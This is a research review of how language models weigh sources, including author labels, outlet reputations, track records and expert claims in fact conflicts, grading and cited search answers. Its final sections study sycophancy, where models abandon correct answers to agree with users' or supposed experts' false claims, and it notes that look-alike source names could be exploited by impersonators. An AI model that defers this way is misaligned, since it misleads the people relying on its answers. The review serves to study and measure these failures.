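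L = 0.2 × KL(old model, unrepeated ‖ new model, unrepeated) + 0.8 × KL(old model, unrepeated ‖ new model, repeated)

KL, or *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources. The researchers tested the trained model on government and social media sources, with subjects it had not seen in training, and added the instruction to assess credibility. The figures below are averages over seven training runs.

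| Conflict | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after | Shift from repetition, before | Shift from repetition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Before the repair, repetition outweighed the preference for government sources in both conflicts, but afterwards it no longer did. The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first conflict and 78.3% in the second. The repair also worked for kinds of source that were not in the training examples.

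The final figures combine training with prompting, and they come from one small model. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the repair would work on other tasks or on real documents, where copies are rarely identical. The method also trains the model to match the original model's preferences, so if the original gave some kind of source too much weight, the repaired model would learn to do the same.

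### Stated credibility and actual choices

Asking a model which source is more credible is much quicker than testing it on thousands of conflicting claims. Schuster and colleagues compared the two methods in each of the 13 models, using 15 pairs of source types, such as government and newspaper or older and younger people.

In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated judgment went in the same direction as its choices between facts and was significantly stronger. It went in the opposite direction in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only models to side with younger people over older ones when facts conflicted, but they named older people as more credible when asked. Models also agreed with each other more in their stated judgments (0.77) than in their choices (0.59).

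A model's stated judgment is therefore a fairly reliable sign of which sources it prefers, but a poor measure of how strong that preference is. It is least reliable for models that behave unusually, whose preferences an auditor would most want to know.

### Real outlets, journals and shops

Tests with invented sources can show how models treat newspapers in general, but not how they respond to a particular newspaper's reputation. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. They presented two versions of a story with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. For research papers they asked about quality, and for products about quality and the seller's reliability. They did not ask which version was true, so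 the results are only indirect evidence of how models handle conflicting facts.

Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some sources over others, and these models tended to rank the sources alike. Shared training data from the web may explain the agreement, but later training also matters. Two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences. The researchers also counted how often outlets appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings, since Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN had low counts but ranked high.

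The preferences changed with the subject. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and medicine and 19% for computer vision. They chose products from Best Buy, an electronics retailer, 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers hid the sources, showed them or swapped them between articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist articles even with the sources hidden, and showing the sources strengthened this tendency. Models often chose right-leaning articles when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The outlet's name thus accounted for much of the apparent preference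 for left-leaning content.

Telling models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew. Instructions worked better when they gave the model something to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, asking GPT-4.1-nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%.

These models are also fairly old, but newer ones behave similarly when they run their own searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. When the researchers swapped the sources of two items that met the same requirements, models chose an item more often when it was attributed to a favoured source than to a disfavoured one. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points across models and types of search.

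A favoured source could also lead a model to select the worse of two items. The researchers looked at pairs where one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the model selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). The figure was 2% when the better item had the favoured source and the worse item the disfavoured one, and 19% when both sources were neutral.

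### Which preferences are defensible?

A preference for a source is defensible if that source is more likely to be right about the question. For example, it is sensible to trust a civil registry over a stranger about a date of birth, and to prefer a local newspaper for local facts or a medical journal for medicine.

The argument for trusting an institution is weaker when it has something at stake. The works department in Orvale is a good source for the year its bridge opened, but less reliable on whether it neglected the bridge's repairs. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they warn that private interests can capture institutions and that members of marginalised groups may know things an official account leaves out. They argue that no single ranking of sources is right in every context. The factual conflicts they tested mostly concern details such as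 dates, headquarters and budgets, so the results do not show whether models would discount an office reporting on its own conduct.

Gender has no evident bearing on whether someone has the right date for a building, so even a slight preference based on gender is hard to justify. An academic title is relevant if it reflects expertise in the subject, but the titles in the experiment did not specify a field.

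Models sometimes make the mistake of rating the same source differently depending on how it is described. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as different levels of prestige, although the two phrases give the same information. GPT-4.1-nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name and 53% under its own social media handle. Some caution about handles makes sense, since anyone can register a similar one, but the researchers attribute the gap to the model's failure to connect the handle with the organisation. They also found that models treated names that looked alike as the same source, which they warn an impersonator could exploit.

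The political preferences are harder to judge. If the favoured outlets were more accurate, a model asked about journalistic standards would have a reason to choose them, but the AllSides experiment did not measure accuracy. An outlet's reputation is also a poor reason to choose an article when the model can read the article itself. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable.

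Relying on a source's reputation can be reasonable when other information is missing. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, when models chose a shop whose listing gave no price, they sometimes explained that the shop was usually cheap. If that were their only reason, the preference should have disappeared once both listings showed the same acceptable price. Instead, it shrank in all five models tested, from 87.6% to 59.3% in Tulu-3-8B but only from 96.4% to 93.6% in Qwen3.5-27B. The remaining preference could come from other details the listings left out, such as delivery or returns, or from a habit that no longer depends on missing information.

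Training can produce such a habit. The same researchers trained three small models on pairs of products in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even in new pairs where both products met the request equally well.

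## Does naming the author change how models rate opinions?

Models often change their rating of an opinion when its author is named, even if the opinion comes with its reasons. The name should matter less in that case, because the reader can judge the reasons directly. A source's name is more useful when the reader has no other way to check a claim, such as a date of birth from a civil registry.

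Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models write short opinions on 24 topics, including lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty, and then rate all the opinions. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, the large model from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. Each wrote 50 paragraphs per topic on "the right position to hold", for a total of 4,800 statements.

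Every model rated every statement under ten prompts, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), for a total of 192,000 ratings. One prompt named no author. The other nine added a phrase such as "written by a person from China". They attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified AI model, or one of the four models by name. The figures below come from the preprint that Germani and Spitale released in May 2025, six months before the article appeared in *Science Advances*.

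In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. The main exception by topic was Taiwan, where DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements was only 56%. Germani and Spitale conclude that fears of rival national ideologies in AI are premature. However, the test was easy, because the models rated positions that they or similar models had called right.

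### Large effects and merely significant ones

The table shows how far a label moved average agreement from the blind condition, in percentage points.

| Supposed author | Topics | DeepSeek | Grok 2 | Mistral | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person from China | Politics and international relations | −24.43 | −14.22 | −4.51 (not significant) | −2.64 |
| An AI model | All | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.85 | +0.60 |
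| A person | All | small fall | small fall | small fall | +0.67 |

All four models agreed less with statements credited to a person from China. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.18 points over all topics. Political topics make up an eighth of the statements but account for about half of that drop. Among these topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.17 on the war in Gaza. Since each topic has the same number of statements, its agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points.

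The penalty for AI authorship is tiny by comparison. The largest, Mistral's, would lower a rating of 95% to about 94%. Three of the models also agreed slightly less when the author was "a person" than when no author was named, so their penalty for an AI author relative to a human one is even smaller. o3-mini instead agreed least when no author was named, and naming either a person or an AI model raised its agreement by almost the same amount.

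Mistral's fall of 0.85 points was statistically significant, but its larger fall of 4.51 points was not. One reason is that the smaller figure is based on 4,800 statements and the larger on only 600. The choice of statistical test may also have contributed, because the test compares the ranks of ratings rather than their averages. If 30 of 600 ratings fell from 95% to 0%, the average would fall by 4.75 points, but the test could easily miss the change because the other 570 ratings would keep nearly the same ranks. A one-point fall in almost every rating would be much easier to detect.

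Large samples can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Fifty paragraphs by one model on one topic probably resemble each other, so they provide less information than fifty unrelated opinions. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which studies models that grade text, uses the document as its unit of analysis, so its sample size is 30 however many ratings each document receives. A similar analysis of Germani and Spitale's data would treat the 24 topics as the sample.

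### What the models seem to be rating

The most extreme cases suggest that the models were no longer rating the argument. DeepSeek rated an argument for Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave 95% to an argument for universal public healthcare from "a person" and 0% to the same text from an American, because the proposal did not match the American system.

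In both cases, the model seems to have rated how well the opinion suited its author. Germani and Spitale regard this as a shortcut learned from associations between countries and views, rather than explicit xenophobia. They also suggest that later training may have rewarded the models for echoing official positions on sensitive topics.

The results on Gaza and healthcare fit the shortcut explanation better than a general bias against China. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements credited to Chinese people and slightly less with those credited to Americans. On healthcare, crediting statements to Americans lowered agreement, most of all in Grok 2. But agreement with statements credited to Chinese people also fell on pandemic policy and public health, where it is less obvious which views a model would associate with them. The researchers also chose the examples, and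 a model's written explanation may not reflect what caused its rating.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by crediting defences of Beijing's policies to Chinese authors. The ratings should fall again if the models distrust Chinese authors in general, but not if they penalise a mismatch between author and opinion.

### Is an author's nationality evidence?

A works department's report about a bridge is evidence because the department has records that the reader lacks. But when someone argues that a free press protects democracy, the reasons are in the text, so they are equally good whether the author is in Lyon or Chengdu.

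A defender of the models could reply that an author's nationality still carries some information. Few opinions rest on argument alone, and someone who has lived under press controls may know more about how they work. An author's loyalties could also lead them to leave out inconvenient facts, and a reader can't detect the omission from the text alone.

This reply is correct, but it supports only small adjustments, often in the opposite direction from those observed. Experience of China should make an author more credible on Chinese media policy. People who argue against their government's position are also less likely to be writing out of loyalty, so the usual reason for discounting a partisan author doesn't apply. Yet DeepSeek's agreement fell most in these cases. If a Chinese author seems unlikely to defend Taiwanese independence, that is a reason to doubt the label, but it adds no reason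 to doubt the argument.

The size of the fall is also hard to defend. For a sense of scale, we can treat the agreement rating as a probability, though it isn't one. A fall from 85% to 1% then divides the odds that the statement is right by about 560. That would be justified only if the author's nationality were about 560 times as likely to accompany a wrong statement as a right one. A fall to exactly 0% would require infinitely strong evidence.

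AI models wrote all the statements in this experiment, including those credited to people, so the penalty for AI authorship did not reflect any real difference in quality. A small penalty is easier to justify when a text contains facts that the reader can't check, since models sometimes invent them.

### Authors' names in grading and peer review

Author labels also affect models that score text for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites work by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in which model graders favoured text labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then an AI model's, and finally "Unknown". This is compatible with the high blind ratings in Germani and Spitale's experiment, because "Unknown" is itself a label and, like "No source available", can read as a warning.

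The names of particular models have less predictable effects. In another experiment cited there, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared to mark itself down, but the names' reputations could explain both results. The effect can also depend on the document. *Same Text, Different Filename* describes an earlier study in which Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher under a rival's name, while Gemini scored a text about the economist Cournot 0.28 points lower under a rival's name.

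Peer review is a more practical test, because a journal or conference could use models to help select papers. *When AI reviews science* (2026) added one sentence to the instructions, saying the same paper came from either a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". The prestigious label raised scores by 0.25 points on average across two models. A shift that small matters only for papers near the acceptance threshold, but a selective conference has many of those.

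*Justice in Judgment* (2025) compared how models rated each paper when it was attributed to eight highly ranked institutions and eight lower-ranked ones. The models tended to favour the highly ranked institutions, and the affiliation changed some accept-or-reject decisions. The preference was clearest in scores calculated from token probabilities, so an audit of the written scores alone would understate it. Differences by author gender were smaller and less consistent.

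*Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers. Models reliably distinguished better papers from worse ones, but they rated papers higher under the names of prominent men and elite institutions than when the papers were anonymous. A grader can therefore pass an accuracy test and still be biased by names. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites studies in which human reviewers who could see the authors' names also favoured famous authors and top universities, although the size of the effect varied by field.

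### Labels that change which documents get cited

Many AI search tools find documents for a question and have a model write an answer that cites them. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues tested whether labelling these documents as human-written or AI-written affects the citations (*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave 500 questions from each of two datasets to GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each question came with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer.

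To separate the label from the writing, the researchers had Llama 3 paraphrase the documents, then presented human and AI versions with correct and swapped labels. They measured *precision*, the share of citations that point to the document with the answer, and *recall*, which here is the share of questions for which the model cites that document at all. The bias is a subtraction:

bias = quality(answer document labelled human, others AI) − quality(answer document labelled AI, others human)

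In a stricter version, Abolghasemi and colleagues kept the original documents and changed only the labels. The table gives precision on one of the datasets, Natural Questions.

| Model | Answer document labelled human, others AI | Answer document labelled AI, others human | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 44.8% | 7.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 45.7% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% | 3.3 points |

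Across both datasets and both measures, the bias ranged from about 3 to 18 points and always favoured documents labelled human. It persisted when random personal names replaced the word "Human". Giving every document the same label produced no consistent pattern. Labels therefore improved the citations only when they happened to point to the right document.

The labels hardly changed the answers. In the comparison above, the share of correct answers differed by at most 2.4 points, and GPT-4's share was slightly higher when the answer document had the AI label. The labels mainly affected which documents the models credited. This preference is hard to defend, because the models could read each document and see whether it contained the answer. The prompt's statement that some documents were AI-generated may have strengthened the preference.

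Outlets' names have a similar effect on political news. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event. They measured the difference between left and right citations as a share of the total:

index = (left − right) / (left + right) × 100%

The index ranged from 4.97% in Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64% in Qwen2.5-14B, so left-leaning articles received 52.5% to 55.3% of the citations. Removing the outlets' names reduced the skew to a slight left-leaning preference. Swapping the names between articles moved the index about as far right as the correct names had moved it left. Conventional search algorithms showed little skew in either case.

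The models correctly identified an article's leaning from its text only 54% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given only the outlet's name, they were right 81% to almost 100% of the time. Like Khan and colleagues, Dai and colleagues did not measure the outlets' accuracy, so the preference may not be political.

### Hiding the author or rating twice

Hiding the author's name is the most direct remedy, and it suits essays and arguments because the text contains most of what the grader needs. Dai and colleagues reject it for news because outlets' names help a model tell reputable journalism from unverified claims, and removing them could lead it to cite misinformation. The name is worth keeping when a model has to take the author's word for a fact. A grader could score an essay's argument without seeing the author's name and check its sources separately.

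*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's press release about Germani and Spitale's study, suggests asking for each rating with and without the source. This would catch a fall from 85% to 0%, but it would not reliably catch a bias of one point, which on a single text looks the same as ordinary variation between answers. A gap between the two ratings also doesn't show which one is right, so the user still has to decide whether the author's identity is relevant. If it isn't, the rating without the source is enough.

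The university also suggests checking the result with a second model, which helps only if the two models have different biases. On political topics, attributing a text to a Chinese author lowered Grok 2's ratings by more than half as much as DeepSeek's, so checking DeepSeek with Grok 2 would miss much of the bias unless Grok 2 rated the text without author information.

Telling the model to be fair has worked worst. Dai and colleagues asked models to keep their citations unbiased, and in another version to analyse each article's political bias first. Both instructions increased the models' preference for left-leaning articles in nearly all cases.

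## Do models use what they are told about a source's reliability?

Suppose two surveyors disagree about a bridge, and a prompt describes one as right in seven of her last eight reports and the other in four of eight. A model might give the weaker surveyor's answer because it fails to identify the better record, or because it identifies the better record but bases its answer on something else. Zhang and colleagues tested for each failure separately. Some of their models identified the better source almost every time but hardly ever changed their answer because of it.

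### Swapping two track records

The test uses 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one scenario, a trusted record shows which cabinet held a binder at 10:00. Two sources later disagree about whether the binder is in the upper or lower cabinet, and the model has to say which location is better supported for 14:00. The prompt also lists eight earlier reports from each source and says whether a trusted check confirmed or contradicted each one. One source was right seven times and the other four.

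The researchers then exchange the two records and keep the current reports the same. If A and B are the two locations, the effect of the swap is:

Δ = P(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

Each probability is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses B. If a model chooses B in 60% of scenarios when B's source has the better record and in 45% when it has the worse one, the effect is 15 percentage points. The effect is 100 points for a model that always sides with the source with the better record and 0 for one whose choices don't depend on the records.

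In separate requests, the researchers ask which source had the higher proportion of correct reports. The table compares the two results for seven of the models, using the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last two columns give the effects of information about whether two reports rest on separate original records or the same one, and about whether a report describes the situation before or after the trusted 10:00 record.

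| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of separate evidence | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 | 68.2 |
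| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points | 5.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 | 44.2 |

The models are almost equally good at identifying the better source, but they range from always using that knowledge to never using it. GPT-6 Sol sided with the source that had the better record every time. Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer before and after the swap in all 300 scenarios.

Identifying the better source is fairly easy, and some models can do it with a poor grasp of the records. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but recovered both exact counts in only 54.5% of cases, and it never recognised a tie when the two sources had equal records. These errors don't explain why it ignored the records, because the effect of the swap was still only 0.7 points in scenarios where the model had identified the better source correctly both times. Poor counting can't explain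 the swap's small effect on GPT-5.4 either, since that model reported individual counts correctly about 95% of the time.

The models that were unresponsive to source reliability still used other evidence. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports had separate origins, and Qwen3.8-27B responded to when an event took place. How much a model responds to a type of evidence also depends on the situation. In the main design, GPT-6 Sol's choices barely changed when the evidence was independent, but they changed by 42.3 points in another design, where a second messenger relayed either the same record as the first or a separate one.

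A low score for using track records doesn't necessarily mean that the model made an error. The trusted morning record is also evidence about where the binder is, and in the swap test both sources' evidence lacked part of the binder's identifier, which weakened both reports. Zhang and colleagues therefore set no correct answer. The test also records only changes of answer, so a model could have become less confident without its score changing. Even so, a source with seven correct reports out of eight deserves more weight than one with four, and it's hard to see why that difference should never matter in 300 scenarios.

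Reasoning may account for part of the gap between models, because the researchers switched it off for the Qwen models but used the providers' own settings for the commercial ones. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.4, one of the commercial models, hardly used the records.

### Getting a model to use the record

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three of the Qwen models give more weight to track records, without giving them new evidence, by adding one of four texts just before the final question. The first was a sham text of irrelevant material. The second restated the relevant facts in a paragraph, and the third listed the same facts in a ledger organised by source. The fourth combined the ledger with a general principle for weighing evidence, which was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events.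 The table shows the effect of swapping track records, in percentage points, over all 500 scenarios.

| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models use the records some of the time. Putting the facts in a ledger made no reliable difference, but adding the principle raised the effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points. When a trusted record settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time under every condition, so the added text did not damage their ability to read plain evidence.

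The increase from restating the facts is more informative about what the models do by default than the effect of the principle. It suggests that the records had little influence partly because they were easy to miss in a long scenario. The principle is an explicit instruction to consider past reliability, so some of its effect may simply be compliance. Its effect still shows that both larger models can use a track record when asked.

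Qwen3.5-9B never used the records, whatever the researchers added. The principle still had some influence, since the effect of giving reports separate origins rose from 36.2 points with the ledger alone to 58.2. A smaller test on 300 scenarios gave Qwen3.8-27B, which was not part of this experiment, the exact number of correct reports for each source, but the effect of swapping the records stayed at 0.0. The same addition raised that effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B. Developers therefore can't assume that clearer presentation will fix the problem in every model.

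### Experts, friends and other models

People often say that an expert or a friend told them something, but they seldom say how many of that source's reports have been correct. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared such labels in Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ questions are about a passage in the prompt, StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions call for moral judgments.

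Before answering, the model read that one, three, five or nine sources had all given the same answer. The sources were described as friends, domain experts or other language models. Their answer was right in a random half of the cases, regardless of which kind of source was named. The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had endorsed it. The first column of results gives the range of their error rates without advice.

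| Dataset | No advice | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

On BoolQ, wrong advice from nine other models raised the error rate by about five points, while the same advice from experts more than tripled it. Friends had almost the same influence as other models. Larger groups had more influence, especially groups of experts.

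Bajaj and Tiganj could also read Llama's token probabilities. When nine sources gave a wrong answer on BoolQ, the log-odds of that answer rose by 7.97 when the sources were labelled as experts, 3.70 for other models and 2.31 for friends. The difference of 4.27 between experts and other models means that the odds of the wrong answer were about 70 times higher with the expert label than with the other-model label.

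In a second experiment, models were given opposite answers by a human and another language model. They rarely changed the answer they had given without advice. On BoolQ, they changed 7.1% of their answers when the human was an expert and 4.1% when the human was a friend. Of the changes made when the human was an expert, 91% on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% of the changes were towards the friend's answer, so the models tended to side with the other language model.

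Trusting nine experts over nine friends is sensible if nothing else is known about them. Nothing in the prompt indicated that these experts were right only half the time, so a model that followed them was making a reasonable inference from false information. Bajaj and Tiganj therefore say their experiments measure sensitivity to labels rather than how well models learn whom to trust.

### When following an expert improves accuracy

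In such a design, following the expert will usually lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on its own, and the expert gives the right answer to a random half. The expert will contradict 450 of the model's correct answers and correct only 50 of its wrong ones. The model would have to be much more willing to abandon a wrong answer than a right one to avoid losing accuracy.

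*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* turns this point into a formula. Let a be the share of initial answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that the model then reverses, and b the share of wrong answers that it reverses. For yes-or-no questions:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Reversing answers raises a model's accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it reverses, and h is the share of correct answers it reverses. At 90% initial accuracy, the model must reverse wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it reverses correct ones.

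In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini was right 91.8% of the time before an expert gave it a short argument for the opposite of its answer. It then corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but also abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers. The corrections raised accuracy by 5.7 points (0.082 × 70.0), and the new errors lowered it by 25.4 points (0.918 × 27.7). Accuracy therefore fell by 19.7 points, even though the model was two and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

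The main experiment used 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After answering, the model received the question again with one of three messages: a request to reconsider, a statement that a second assistant disagreed, or a statement that a second assistant specialising in the subject disagreed. Neither assistant gave a reason. When the specialist disagreed, all five models lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

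Comparing the specialist with the anonymous assistant shows how much the label itself contributed.

| Model | Extra reversals from the expert label | Change in accuracy from the expert label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 points | −5.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.2 points | −3.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 points | −0.9 (uncertain) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 points | +0.3 (uncertain) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 points | +2.4 points |

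The label made Llama and Mistral reverse their answers about equally often, but it clearly reduced accuracy only in Llama. In Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the loss of accuracy came from the disagreement, not the label. Gemini kept more of its correct answers when the disagreeing assistant was described as a specialist. The researchers suggest the mention of expertise may have led it to reread the excerpt.

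The prompts in this experiment also contained different amounts of filler text, so the table does not isolate the label perfectly. The stricter test, with identical arguments and no filler, found only a small effect in newer models but a larger one in older models. The expert label increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their accuracy fell by 2.8 to 4.8 points, although only GPT-4o-mini's loss was statistically clear.

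A further experiment varied how reliable the expert sounded. The table gives the share of answers that each model reversed.

| Description of the source | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who "may be wrong" | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| Expert | 7.8% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| Expert with a track record | 8.8% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.0% |

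Every model responded in the sensible direction, but some of the responses seem out of proportion to the information given. The caveat that an expert may be wrong adds almost no information, since it is true of any expert, yet it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's reversals by more than four-fifths. A stated track record is more informative, but it increased that model's reversals by only one point. Claude may have treated the caveat as a hint that this particular expert was mistaken.

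The researchers also told models to change their answer only if the excerpt supported the change. In three commercial models, this instruction cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76 when the other assistant gave only an answer. The instruction helped much less when the other assistant gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of switching to a wrong answer fell only from 24.7% to 20.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate did not change significantly.

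The newest models did not all share this weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever reversed an answer when an expert simply disagreed, and it was the only model tested whose accuracy did not fall. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell by 8.8 points in the same test.

### Sycophancy as a response to testimony

Much of the research on models that give in to false claims studies claims made by the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along too readily with the user's beliefs or preferences. A common explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so training on those ratings teaches the model to seek approval. But a user who says "I believe the answer is B" is also giving testimony, and the model may treat it like a report from anyone else and give it too much weight.

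In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They selected difficult multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer that another model had picked as most plausible. The endorsement came from the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

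All of these sources led models to give up correct answers. Experts, reference works and tools had much more influence than the user, and the user had more than someone the user had merely asked. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

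These results are hard to explain by deference to the user alone. The user did influence models more than the third party did, so some special deference is possible. But the third party's answer reached the model second-hand ("I asked someone else, and they said"), so a careful reader might also give it less weight.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether models go along with a user's false belief to accommodate the person reading the answer. They told the model in one version that the user would see its reply, and in the other that only a private grader would. In both, they said that the score depended only on being correct. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both versions. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the reply and could act on that information in another task, so the models had not simply missed the difference.

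This is good evidence against the idea that models adjust their answers to whoever is reading, but weaker evidence about the role of training. A model that learned to agree with users because they rewarded agreement might keep the habit when no user is present.

### The cost of a less deferential model

If sycophancy is part of a general response to testimony, reducing it could also make a model ignore good advice. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions that the models had first answered wrongly and having the source endorse the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the right answer 21% of the time when the user suggested it and 27% when a credible source did. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus would look far better than Sonnet on a test of sycophancy, but it also accepted far fewer corrections.

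The two models might differ only because Opus was more confident in its original answers. To rule this out, the researchers also compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy, such as an instruction to put truth before the user's approval. These measures mentioned only users, but they also reduced deference to other sources. The drop in deference to users correlated closely with the drop in deference to other sources, at 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

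In the open models, the researchers also looked for a shared mechanism. For each parameter w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss L, which is higher when the model is less likely to give the sycophantic answer:

predicted change in loss = −w × ∂L/∂w

They excluded the parameters that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. From the rest of each model's billions of parameters, they set to zero the 1,000 that scored highest on 512 examples of deference to users. This left general abilities largely intact. Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%.

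The change also reduced the influence of credible sources, although none appeared in the 512 examples. The table shows how much each claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Model | Wrong answer from user | Wrong answer from reliable source | Right answer from user | Right answer from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 5.59 | 6.49 | 5.91 | 6.14 |
| Llama, changed | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 2.86 |
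| Qwen, original | 16.37 | 24.97 | 19.06 | 24.86 |
| Qwen, changed | 9.42 | 15.91 | 13.29 | 18.72 |

By this measure, the intervention weakened the effect of users' wrong claims by 35% in Llama, but weakened the effect of correct claims from reliable sources by 53%. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 42% and 25%, respectively. Without the intervention, a user's bare opinion moved Llama nearly as far as a claim from a source described as reliable, so most of the movement must have come from the presence of the claim rather than the label.

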